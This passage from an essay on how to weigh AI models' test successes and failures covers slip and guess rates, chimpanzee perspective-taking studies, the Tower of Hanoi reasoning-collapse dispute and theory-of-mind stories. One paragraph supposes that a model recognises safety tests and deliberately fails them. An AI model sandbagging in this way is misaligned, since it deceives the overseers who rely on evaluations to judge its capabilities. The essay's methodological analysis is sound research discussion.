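Andrews and Birch conclude that a sign that can be gamed loses its evidential value. This is true of the robotic patient, whose expression is no better evidence than the hidden puppeteer's movements, but it is too strong as a general rule. For other systems and other capacities, the possibility of imitation may raise the guess rate without bringing it up to 1 − s.

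Human text describes failures as well as successes. The 2026 paper *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* considers a proposal by Wekenborg and colleagues to use language models in research on mental disorders. They gave several models scenarios meant to evoke states such as sadness and anxiety, and the models rated how intense each state was. A mindfulness exercise, supplied as text, then lowered the ratings. But the training text includes clinical textbooks, questionnaires and patients' own accounts, so the models might have been continuing the kind of story found there. A rat's behaviour can't be explained this way, because rats haven't read descriptions of mental disorders. So if a chatbot behaves like an anxious person and does badly on a test, its behaviour may be weak evidence of anxiety and of whatever incapacity anxiety would cause.

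### Can training explain a success away?

Da Pelo and colleagues similarly argue that Centaur's close match to human choices is unsurprising, given its training. If a tester was already 98% sure of a result, seeing it can raise their credence that the system has the capacity from 50% to at most about 51%. The tester would have been less sure that Centaur would match human choices in experiments that differ from its training data, so a match there could count for more.

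Grzankowski and colleagues object that a training explanation doesn't automatically replace a mental one. To explain a capacity away, a critic has to show that we can't accept both explanations and that the training explanation is better. Both requirements are harder to meet than critics often assume. A neuroscientist can explain why someone reached for a glass by describing nerve signals, and most people would still say she reached for it because she was thirsty. A model might likewise have learned to predict words by acquiring an ability to reason.

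They also complain that the explanation "it was trained to predict the next word" applies to every output a language model could produce, so we can't use it to predict which ones to expect. A model might have learned to complete the earlier stories about moved objects from superficial patterns, or it might have acquired a general ability to reason about beliefs. The training explanation is consistent with both. If we suppose that the model relies on superficial patterns, we can predict that small changes to the stories will cause mistakes, but that supposition goes beyond the facts about training.

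The example of a pupil shows what each argument gets right. If we learn that she has done thousands of long-division exercises, her correct answers in the exam no longer surprise us, and they add little to our confidence that she can divide. But learning about the exercises should already have raised that confidence. Training can make a success less informative while also giving us reason to expect the capacity, and a critic who uses it only to discount the success overlooks the second effect.

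The size of the other half depends on the capacity. Practice at predicting solutions to logic problems is a plausible way to learn logic. We have much less reason to think that practice at predicting descriptions of pain would make a system feel pain, and Grzankowski and colleagues make an exception for such reports. They largely agree here with Birch, who says that the two explanations of an AI's apparent feelings compete. Both explanations could be true, as they are of a patient who is in pain and also exaggerates to get the doctor's attention. But an AI's signs of pain are weak evidence because they would probably appear without the pain.

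Birch wants researchers to look for computational features that a system can't fake, instead of relying on behaviour, although he wrote in 2024 that we lacked the access to language models' inner workings that this requires. Others have suggested making models' reports about themselves more reliable by training them to describe their own workings accurately, using questions whose answers a computer can check. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), we are still far from that.

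## Failures produced by the test: chimpanzees, nested sentences and long puzzles

A high slip rate weakens the evidence from failures, just as a high guess rate weakens the evidence from successes. People who doubt a negative result therefore look for something in the test that would have made even a capable system fail. Psychologists had a long dispute of this kind about chimpanzees before the same question arose about chatbots.

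### Begging from people and competing with rivals

In *What Young Chimpanzees Know about Seeing* (1996), Daniel Povinelli and Timothy Eddy asked whether chimpanzees understand that others see things. Their chimpanzees had learned to beg for food by reaching through a hole in a transparent partition. The researchers then offered them two people to beg from, only one of whom could see them. In some trials, one person wore a blindfold over her eyes and the other wore one over her mouth. In others, one had a bucket over her head and the other held a bucket beside her head.

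The chimpanzees begged from both people about equally often, though they preferred someone facing them to someone with her back turned. But when both people turned their backs and one looked over her shoulder, the chimpanzees chose at random again. They seemed to be responding to the front of a body, without considering who could see.

Brian Hare and colleagues (2000) suspected that the task was unnatural, because chimpanzees compete for food far more than they hand it to each other. They put a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee in rooms on opposite sides of a third room, which contained two pieces of food. Both animals could see one piece, but a barrier hid the other from the dominant. A dominant chimpanzee usually takes whatever food it wants, so the subordinate does better to go for the hidden piece. Subordinates preferred the hidden piece, even when they had a short head start and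 so couldn't simply react to the dominant's movements. The preference disappeared when the barrier was transparent.

If Hare's group is right, the begging test has a very high slip rate. A chimpanzee that doesn't understand seeing picks the right person half the time by luck. One that understands seeing but doesn't apply this to begging from people also picks at random, so s and g are both 0.5. Because they add up to 1, a failure would be no evidence about whether the chimpanzee understands seeing.

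Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk replied in 2003 that the success proved just as little. A subordinate could have learned from past conflicts to leave food alone when there is a clear line between the food and a dominant animal's face. An animal following this rule would make the same choices as one that understood seeing. Their argument is a reason to raise our estimate of the guess rate of Hare's test, just as Hare's argument was a reason to raise our estimate of the slip rate of Povinelli's.

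Povinelli and Vonk proposed separating the two explanations by letting the animals learn from their own experience that they could see through one covering but not another, then testing whether they applied this to somebody else. Karg and colleagues ran a version of the experiment in 2015. During the test both coverings looked opaque from the chimpanzee's side, so the animal had to remember what it had been like to look through them. The chimpanzees took this into account when competing with a person for food, but not when they only had to follow a person's gaze. A rule learned from watching rivals and barriers doesn't readily explain their success in the food task, and the difference between the two tasks supports Hare's view that competition matters.

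Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli (2002) repeated the competition experiment but did not find the preference for hidden food. Bräuer, Call and Tomasello (2007) found it again, and suggested that the layout of the 2002 test had changed how strongly the animals competed. Both sides have therefore blamed the test for results they didn't expect, and new experiments have done more than argument to show when they were right to do so.

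### What can make a language model fail

Millière and Rathkopf distinguish three kinds of auxiliary factor in language models. Task demands are things a test requires besides the capacity it is meant to measure. Computational limits prevent a model from doing as much work as a problem needs. Interference occurs when one process inside a network disrupts another that would have produced the right answer.

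Their main example of a task demand is a dispute about nested grammar. In "The dogs that the boy near the trees feeds are hungry", the verb "feeds" has to agree with "boy", although "trees" is closer, and "are" has to agree with "dogs", much further back. Lakretz and colleagues reported in 2022 that people handled difficult sentences of this kind better than language models did. But the people received instructions, training and feedback, while the models got no preparation.

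Andrew Lampinen (2023) gave large models a few example sentences in the prompt, much less help than the people had received. The models then did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

The examples probably didn't teach the models the grammar, because there were only a handful of them and Lampinen found that the benefit didn't depend on their particular words or structures. He also reanalysed the human results and found that people may not have been above chance on the hardest sentences when they started. This is a direct estimate of the slip rate. If fluent speakers fail an unfamiliar grammar task about as often as they would by guessing, a model's failure on the same task is hardly evidence that it lacks the grammar. But Lampinen used larger models than Lakretz's group, so his result doesn't establish that the original models had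 the capacity.

The form of the question can be a task demand too. Language models assign a probability to each possible next word, so a tester can give a model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and check whether it assigns a higher probability to "are" than to "is". The tester can also ask which word should come next, but then the model has to understand the question and report its own preference. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared these methods on six models. Reading the probabilities generally gave results as good as asking or better, and the two methods agreed less as the question became less like ordinary word prediction. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a question about grammar isn't conclusive evidence that a model lacks the grammatical knowledge. It is still good evidence that the model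 can't reliably answer such questions, which may be what a user cares about.

Models' miscounting of the r's in "strawberry" belongs here too. Grzankowski and colleagues attribute it to the chunks in which models receive text. A tester can check this by typing the word with a space after each letter. If the model then counts correctly, the chunks were probably the problem. If it still fails, the case for a weakness in counting is much stronger.

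Limiting a model's computation can make it fail a problem it could otherwise solve, just as a student may fail to do in her head what she could easily do on paper. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing a variable number of times before it answers. In one problem, someone makes lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and has to buy larger jars because something was too big, and the model must say what. The model favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks", the right answer, after more, though nothing else about the model or the question had changed.

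Most language models benefit similarly from writing out their working. Reasoning models are given extra training to do this at length, so a failure with plenty of room to work should be more informative about them. In 2025 a group at Apple reported such failures.

### The Tower of Hanoi and the river

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle that they could make longer without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the shortest solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent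 is there too.

The researchers ran each model 25 times at each puzzle size, and a program checked every move. A single wrong move counted as a failure. Accuracy declined as the puzzles grew and then fell to nearly zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but models began to fail at seven or eight disks. In the river-crossing puzzle, Claude failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

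Two other findings seemed to point to something worse than carelessness. As the puzzles approached the size at which a model's accuracy collapsed, the model began to write less working, even though it had plenty of room left. When the prompt included a complete method for solving the puzzle, the models still failed at about the same point. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models do not develop a general ability to solve problems.

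*A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, a commentary in Communications of the ACM, welcomed the result, pointing out that beginners in computer science routinely program a solution to the Tower of Hanoi. It conceded that many people make mistakes with eight disks, but replied that we have computers precisely because people are bad at such things. That is a fair complaint about a machine's usefulness, but if many people who can reason fail the test, its slip rate for the ability to reason is high, whatever we expect of computers.

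### Which criticisms held up

The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), which credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. One of its criticisms was correct. The river-crossing puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so Apple's program had marked models as failing when they didn't solve impossible puzzles.

Shojaee and colleagues removed those puzzles from a revised version and replied, correctly, that the models they tested had already failed with three pairs. But Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, gave only solvable versions to another reasoning model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It had little trouble when the boat held two, and when the boat held four, it reliably brought 100 pairs across in up to 200 moves. The hardest versions had four or five pairs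 and a boat for three, which leaves very few ways to succeed. The original failures were therefore poor evidence about reasoning models in general.

Lawsen's argument about output limits is weaker. Models read and write text in chunks called tokens, and Apple limited each answer to 64,000. Lawsen estimates that each move in the Tower of Hanoi takes about ten tokens. Fifteen disks would need about 330,000, so nobody should have counted failures at that size, and Apple's revised version stops at twelve disks. But eight disks need only about 2,600 tokens, so the limit doesn't explain failures at that size.

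Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse comes well before the limit, but now argues that models choose to stop early, citing one that stopped listing moves "to avoid making this too long". However, if a model had only cut its answer short, the moves it did list would be correct, and Apple found wrong moves early on. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came after 40 or 50 of the 255 moves.

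Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also tested whether the length of the answer caused the failures. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each time continuing from its last answer. It still failed at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle at four disks, often moving back and forth without getting closer to a solution. So the length of the answer cannot fully explain the failures.

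Lawsen had meanwhile asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded in a small number of trials. Shojaee and colleagues answered that such programs are probably in the training data, and compared the request to letting a student use software in an integration exam. They are right that this test of reasoning has a high guess rate, since a model could have memorised a textbook program. But the result makes it harder to blame the failures on ignorance of the method. A model that can write the program but still goes wrong after 40 moves has trouble carrying out the method.

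### Small errors over many steps

Such trouble may not need a special explanation. In Lawsen's example, a model gets each token right with probability 0.9999. If its errors are independent, it has only a 37% chance of writing 10,000 tokens without a mistake.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, develop a more realistic version for long, repetitive tasks, which include arithmetic and the Tower of Hanoi. At each step of such a task, a model has to attend to the few relevant items among many similar ones. Raju and Netrapalli suppose that it does this slightly inexactly, that the inaccuracies build up with the length of the task, and that the model gives a wrong answer once they pass a threshold. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong, q. When q is 2 it reduces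 to

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r × c²))

where c is the length of the task. The table applies this to the Tower of Hanoi, taking c to be the number of moves and using an invented noise rate of 0.0001.

| Disks | Moves | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | almost 100% |
| 6 | 63 | 92% |
| 7 | 127 | 46% |
| 8 | 255 | 14% |
| 9 | 511 | 4% |

On a graph this would look like a collapse at seven or eight disks, although the imaginary model does not change between five disks and nine. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts. It fitted the results of three reasoning models from 2025 well in most cases, deviated systematically in some, and failed completely on one task.

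Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had tried to rule out a simpler version of this explanation. Language models normally choose each token partly at random, and a long answer gives them many chances to choose a wrong one. When the researchers switched off the randomness in DeepSeek-R1, its accuracy collapsed at eight disks. With the randomness on, it still solved 18% of the eight-disk puzzles. So random token choice is not the cause. But the inaccuracies that Raju and Netrapalli describe are in the model's parameters, so switching off the randomness would not remove them.

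Their account would also explain why telling the models the method didn't help, because a model that already has the method but fails to execute it gains little from instructions. It doesn't obviously explain why the models wrote less working on the hardest puzzles, or why Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made its first mistake earlier with twelve disks than with ten. Length can't be all that matters either, since Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 200 moves on the river-crossing puzzle and fewer than 255 on the disk puzzle.

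People in this dispute have confused two claims about capacity. The collapse is strong evidence that the models of 2025 could not carry out a long procedure exactly, as Apple's group also concluded. It is much weaker evidence that they could not work out how to solve a problem, because a system that could work out the solution would probably still fail if it made occasional slips.

Later models still have some difficulty with execution. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (February 2026) tested two leading models on problems in which each step depends on the ones before. The models solved only 1% of the deepest problems on their own, but 44 out of 50 when they could write and run programs. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the puzzle method to nine puzzles and to newer models such as GPT-5 Pro, and also attributes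 collapse to small errors that compound as the solution gets longer.

The broader claim, that such systems run into a basic barrier to general reasoning, has held up less well. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) lists among AI's recent achievements a gold-medal performance at the ICPC World Finals, a programming contest for university teams, and AI-assisted, computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The guess rate for results like these is practically zero, so a tester who had lowered her credence in general reasoning because of the Tower of Hanoi should now raise it a long way.

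### Failures on easy questions

Kelly and colleagues at Google wanted to know how often models that can do advanced mathematics still fail at simple things. Their exam has 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

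The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the researchers gave each one to the models several times. On a single try, the five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time. Given four tries, they solved at least one question in every group. But their average score fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. The weakest model scored 80 points lower when it had to be reliable than when one success was enough.

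For most of these questions, then, the best models have the capacity and sometimes slip. A model is very unlikely to name five colours in the right order by luck, so one correct answer is better evidence about the capacity than one wrong answer. But the slips may matter more than the capacity to someone deciding whether to let a model work unsupervised.

The scores don't measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries and the failure would strike people as absurd. This excluded easy questions that models always answer correctly. The method was a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it makes failures look more common than they are.

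Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped far less with pictures than with text and symbols, so a limit on computation is probably not the main cause. Other tests from the same autumn gave similar results. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 short questions about things that people see easily, found consistent weaknesses.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorts models' mistakes by type. A model got one picture wrong in which a man in a black beanie looks to the right while the rest of his group look ahead or slightly to the left. When models could work on 387 such tasks in several steps as agents, the number of times they misidentified an object or person fell from 181 to 147. But the number of times they mistook an overlap in a flat picture for an alignment in space only fell from 102 to 101.

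A wrong answer about the mugs is therefore weak evidence that a model can't count, just as a wrong answer about "strawberry" is. It is much better evidence that the model doesn't see the steam. A tester could find out which it is by describing each mug in words and asking again.

### Repeating a faulty test

Testers often respond to doubts about a failure by running more trials. This helps if the failure might have been bad luck, but not if something in the test makes every system fail.

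Suppose a test has a 20% chance of containing such a fault, and that without the fault its slip rate and guess rate are both 0.05. (The figures are invented.) A system with the capacity then fails with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 0.24. A system without it fails with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95, or 0.96. One failure therefore multiplies the odds that a system has the capacity by 0.24 / 0.96, or 0.25.

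If the tester repeats the test, a fault in it is present either every time or never. The probability of five failures in a row is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05⁵, barely more than 0.2, if the capacity is present, and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95⁵, or about 0.82, if it is absent. Together, the five failures multiply the odds that the capacity is present by about 0.24. Treating them as independent would give a multiplier of 0.25⁵, or about 0.001.

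The table shows what should happen to a tester who starts with 50% credence in the capacity.

| Failures in a row | Credence in the capacity | Credence that the test has a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% |
| 1 | 20% | 33% |
| 2 | 18% | 36% |
| 5 | 20% | 39% |
| 20 | 29% | 58% |
| 100 | 49% | 99% |

After the second failure, further failures raise her credence in the capacity. On a working test, even a system without the capacity would pass one time in 20 by luck. A hundred failures in a row would be very unlikely on such a test, so the test is almost certainly broken, and her credence returns to about where it started. Apple's river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs were also broken tests, so no number of failures on them could show anything about a model's ability to plan.

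### When blaming the test becomes an excuse

No capacity is enough for success by itself, so a prediction that a system will pass a test also assumes that it has understood the instructions, has room to answer and is marked correctly, among other things. If it fails, it follows only that the system lacks the capacity or that at least one of these assumptions is false. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine, who pointed out that one can keep any belief by giving up enough others.

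Astronomers have faced the same problem. In the 1840s, Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. Some astronomers kept the theory and proposed that an unknown planet was disturbing the orbit, and observers found Neptune close to where the calculations put it. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan. This was reasonable, but continuing to believe in Vulcan became less reasonable as years of searching failed to find it. Einstein's theory of gravity later explained Mercury's orbit without another planet.

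An explanation that attributes a failure to the test should likewise predict something besides that failure. Usually it predicts that a capable system will succeed once the suspected factor is removed, which can be checked by testing again without it. Lampinen's explanation passed this check when the models got their examples, and so did the objection about impossible river crossings. The claim that the Tower of Hanoi answers were simply too long did not pass, because Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed when it could answer a few moves at a time.

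A tester can learn more from one retest of this kind than from any number of repetitions. In the example with invented figures, one failure lowers her credence from 50% to 20%, and four more on the same test leave it at 20%. If she instead uses a new test that has the same error rates and that she knows is free of the fault, a second failure lowers her credence to about 1%, while a success raises it to 83%.

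A defender who also rejects the second failure has to find another fault. If five different tests each have an independent 20% chance of a fault, five failures multiply the odds that the AI has the capacity by about 0.001. A new excuse for each failure soon becomes very implausible, as it does when a critic explains away a run of passes.

The retest also has to measure the same capacity as the original test. Asking for a program instead of a list of moves means the model doesn't have to carry out hundreds of steps, but it also lets the model repeat a textbook answer. Replacing begging with competition gave the chimpanzees a reason to care what others could see, but it also let them use rules learned from earlier fights. In both cases, the change that lowered the slip rate may have raised the guess rate, so a success on the new test needs as much scrutiny as the failure on the old one.

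Some factors are hard to remove. If a safety tester suspects that a model recognises tests and deliberately fails them, she can make the next test look more like ordinary use, but the model may recognise that one too. Her suspicion can then explain any failure without ever predicting a success. She can still look for other signs of deliberate failure, such as unexpectedly good performance outside tests or evidence from inside the model. If she finds none where she would expect some, she should become less confident in her suspicion and treat the failures as stronger evidence that the model lacks the capacity.

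## Theory-of-mind stories: should one failure outweigh many successes?

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend. Psychologists often test it in children with false-belief stories, such as the moved-object stories described earlier. To answer correctly, a child has to separate what she knows from what the character knows. Since 2023 researchers have disagreed about language models that pass many of these tests but fail when someone changes a detail in the story. They disagree partly about the models and partly about how much a few failures should count against many successes.

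### The cat and the popcorn

Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, used two kinds of story. In the first, someone moves an object while a character is away. John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, Mark moves the cat to a box, and John comes back. In the second, a container has the wrong label. Sam finds a bag of popcorn with "chocolate" written on it, can't see inside, and reads the label.

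Research assistants who did not know the hypothesis wrote 20 new stories of each kind, in case the standard ones were in the models' training data. For each story, a model had to complete three sentences, one about the facts and two about the character's belief. It then had to do the same with the two places or foods swapped, and it failed the story if it made a single mistake.

GPT-3.5, from November 2022, solved all 20 stories about moved objects and 17 of the 20 about labels. Kosinski compared this to the performance of nine-year-old children. An earlier version of GPT-3 had solved about 30% of the stories, fewer than five-year-olds do.

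He also tried to rule out simple shortcuts. When he shuffled the words of the cat story 10,000 times, GPT-3.5 completed all three sentences correctly for only 11% of the versions, so it wasn't relying on word counts alone. He also tested a story in which Mark moved the cat while John was watching. The model's probability that John would look in the basket then fell to 10%, so it was not simply naming the place where John had put the cat. Neither check rules out the possibility that the model relied on a subtler verbal pattern.

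Kosinski argued that either something like theory of mind had emerged in the models as their language improved, or GPT-3.5 had found unknown patterns in language that let it solve the stories without theory of mind. In the second case, he argued, people might solve the stories the same way, and psychologists would have to re-examine decades of research based on these tests.

### Ullman's alterations

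In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) changed Kosinski's example stories in ways that should not confuse anyone with a theory of mind. He gave the altered stories to GPT-3.5 and recorded the probability of each completion.

| Change to the story | GPT-3.5's answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam believes it is full of chocolate | 95% |
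| Sam cannot read | Sam believes it is full of chocolate | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her it contains popcorn | Sam believes it is full of chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Sam believes it is full of chocolate | 87% |
| Mark has phoned John to say he will move the cat | John thinks the cat is in the basket | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks the cat is in the basket | 99% |

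All six answers are wrong, but the model did not fail every question about these stories. When the bag was transparent and the model had to complete a sentence about what Sam loves eating, it correctly favoured popcorn over chocolate, by 58% to 36%. Ullman had first reported a wrong answer here too, then traced it to an extra space in his text. An answer that a stray space can reverse is poor evidence of any stable trait in the model, including an inability.

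The story about Mark may also be flawed, because the line that neither man knows what happened in the room while they were away might suggest that somebody had moved the cat again. This makes the 99% slightly weaker evidence of a failure than it looks.

Ullman concluded that researchers should start with a strong presumption that a model lacks theory of mind, because people readily see minds where there are none. He also concluded that outlying failures should outweigh average success. Suppose a machine correctly answers a hundred questions such as 5 × 5 and 3 × 7, then completely fails on 213 × 261. It would be silly to average the results and call the machine more than 99% successful at multiplication, because the failure suggests that it had memorised the answers and never learned a general method.

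### A test can work for children and not for models

Ullman expected later models to pass his altered stories, so he also answered Kosinski's dilemma directly. He argued that we can accept the tests as valid for people and still doubt that a machine has theory of mind when it passes them, because we judge minds partly by what we know about the processes that produce the behaviour. We can ignore a recorded message that tells us to have a nice day, but it would be rude to ignore a person who said the same thing.

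The error rates show why this is consistent. Language models have read far more than any child, so they are likelier to pass through a verbal pattern alone. Suppose that anyone with a theory of mind passes a story 90% of the time, and that among those without it, 5% of children pass but 60% of language models do. From a starting credence of 50%, a pass then raises the credence to 95% for a child and 60% for a model. (These figures are invented.)

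Two years later, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, illustrated the point with a robot. Psychologists sometimes test whether a child or an animal recognises itself by putting a red dot on its forehead and watching whether it touches the dot after looking in a mirror. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass the test, but we wouldn't have to conclude that it recognises itself or that the test is worthless for children.

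Both of Kosinski's options can also be partly right. A surprising pass can raise our credence in the capacity and lower our trust in the test, as in the earlier example of the tester.

The sceptical default is harder to assess. It is coherent as a low starting credence, and Ullman does not make it an axiom, since he believes a machine could in principle have any human mental ability. But a low starting credence doesn't reduce the weight of later evidence. If a sceptic starts at 5% and a model passes an altered story on which s and g are both 0.05, she should move to 50%. People's habit of seeing minds everywhere is mainly a reason to distrust our own reactions. Someone who both starts low and discounts each success because of this habit may be counting the same reason twice.

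### When one failure is enough

The multiplication example works because the hundred easy questions barely distinguish the two explanations. A machine could pass them with either a general method or a memorised table. On the hard question, suppose a machine with a general method fails 5% of the time and one with a memorised table fails 99.9% of the time. Someone who still gives the general method a 50% chance after the easy questions should drop to about 5% if the machine fails the hard one, and rise to about 99.9% if it passes. The hard question therefore outweighs the easy ones whether the machine passes or fails, and failures have no special status.

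This makes Ullman's argument easier to defend than that of the tester whose credence would move to 51% after a success and 1% after a failure on the same test. She needed a slip rate of almost zero, but Ullman compares different tests, so he only needs the slip rate on the harder test to be fairly low.

Even his example depends on that. Many people who know how to multiply would get 213 × 261 wrong without paper, and a language model may also need to write out its working.

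The same goes for stories. Suppose that a model with a theory of mind has a 90% chance of passing 20 standard stories in a row, and a model without one has a 50% chance, because it may have learned a verbal pattern that fits them all. Twenty passes then raise a 50% credence that the model has a theory of mind to only 64%. The model is next given an altered story, which a model relying on the pattern fails 95% of the time. The table shows how the result should change the 64%, again with invented figures.

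| Slip rate on the altered story | Credence after failure | Credence after success |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 97% |
| 50% | 49% | 95% |
| 80% | 60% | 88% |

One failure outweighs 20 successes if the slip rate is 5%, roughly cancels them at 50%, and hardly matters at 80%. Success on the altered story is strong evidence at all three rates, because the pattern very rarely produces it.

How a tester found the failure also matters. If a capable model fails on 10% of altered stories, a critic who tries 20 of them has an 88% chance of finding at least one failure to publish. Ullman does not list every alteration he tried, but it is unlikely that he had merely collected rare failures. In a later systematic test by Shapira and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were each right only 18.8% of the time when the container was transparent.

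Kosinski's own later paper, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), also supported Ullman about GPT-3.5. Each of the 40 tasks now consisted of one false-belief story, three closely matched stories in which the character's belief was true, and reversed versions of all four. A model had to get all eight right to solve a task. GPT-3.5's score fell from over 90% to 20%. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, which Kosinski compared to the performance of six-year-olds.

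The 20% may understate the model's performance, because a set of eight stories counts only if every answer is right. If a model's errors were independent, it could get 82% of the individual stories right and still complete only 20% of the sets. But a model that always expected a false belief would complete none, so GPT-4's 75% is much better evidence of theory of mind than GPT-3.5's original score.

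### What went wrong with the transparent bag

People's answers give some idea of the slip rate on the altered stories. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, gave alterations like Ullman's to 757 people, who failed on half of them. People still did significantly better than the models, but Ullman was too optimistic in assuming that such changes would not trouble anyone with a theory of mind.

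Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, looked for the step at which models went wrong. In one of their 14 stories, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam". She reads the label and is delighted, and the model has to choose whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. The researchers added a few words at a time, with each addition spelling out something a reader would normally infer, and ran every version 20 times.

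| What the story says | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 19% | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She also recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |

Choosing at random would give 50%, so both models systematically chose the label on the first three versions. Explaining transparency made no difference. GPT-4 improved greatly only when the story said that Anna recognised the contents, which suggests that it had not been inferring that someone who looks at something knows what it is.

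An easier story can also be easier to pass by a shortcut, so Pi and colleagues tried two further versions on GPT-4. It was right 27% of the time when the story said Anna recognised what the label said, and 56% of the time when it said she "visualizes" what is inside. The second version mentions the contents just as late in the story as the version GPT-4 did well on, so GPT-4's success there did not come simply from repeating the last thing it had read about.

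Pi and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was doing something more sophisticated than matching familiar stories, since the version it passed was no closer to the standard stories than Ullman's was. But they added that the link between seeing and knowing is arguably part of theory of mind, and that a reasoner with a robust grasp of other minds should not need it spelled out.

Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, are more lenient, attributing many of these errors to the models' limited knowledge of the world, since a model trained only on text has never seen a transparent bag. This explanation fits the results poorly. If the problem were ignorance of transparent things, telling GPT-4 that anyone could see inside should have helped. GPT-4 lacked something closer to psychological than physical knowledge, so its failure is evidence against a full theory of mind,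 though not against the narrower ability to work out what someone will believe given what she has noticed.

Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) suggested in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* that if a model wrongly attributes a false belief to someone looking at a transparent container, this would be a sign that developers had explicitly trained it on such tests. The mistake would be some evidence of this, but a model would also make it if it didn't infer that someone who can see the contents knows what they are.

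### Caution that looks like ignorance

Strachan and colleagues also gave models and people tests of irony, hints, misdirection and faux pas. GPT-4 matched or beat people on all of them except the faux pas test. In one story from that test, Jill has just put up new curtains in her new house. Her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will get new ones. The test asks whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no.

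GPT-4 recognised that Jill would be hurt, but usually answered that the story didn't say whether Lisa knew. This is strictly true, but it is scored as a mistake. The GPT models answered that the character did know in only two of 349 responses.

The researchers considered three explanations. GPT-4 might be unable to infer what Lisa knew. It might recognise both possibilities but not which was more likely. Or it might infer that Lisa probably didn't know, but not commit to that answer without proof. So they asked GPT-4 whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, and it answered correctly for every story.

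But "didn't know" was always the correct answer, so a model that always gave it would also have scored perfectly. To check for this, the team wrote new stories in which the remark suggested that the speaker knew, that she didn't, or neither. GPT-4's answers changed with the story, much as people's did. But LLaMA2-70B, a Meta model that had outscored people on the original test, did not distinguish the stories that implied knowledge from the neutral ones. It also reported an offensive remark in every story, including those without one.

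The original test therefore ranked the two models the wrong way round. The one that failed was sensitive to what the speaker knew, while the one with the nearly perfect score seems to have been biased towards answering no. Between these two models, failure was a better sign of the capacity than success. In this case, the follow-up questions, rather than any general rule about failures or successes, showed what the scores meant.

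### The robustness strategy

Ullman's argument follows the robustness strategy mentioned earlier. Grzankowski and colleagues compare it to a tutor whose student does well on her arithmetic tests but only as well as chance on other teachers' tests. The tutor starts to wonder whether the student has been cheating, or has memorised questions that she reuses. They set out the reasoning in three steps:

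1. If a model has a capacity, it should perform robustly on every type of task for which that capacity is sufficient.
2. The model fails a task of this type.
3. We should therefore lower our credence that it has the capacity, which is no longer the best explanation of its successes.

The conclusion is suitably modest, since it is only that we should lower a credence. Most of the difficulty is in the second step, because auxiliary factors can also cause a failure. The transparent-bag story, for example, seemed to require only theory of mind until Pi and colleagues analysed what else it involves.

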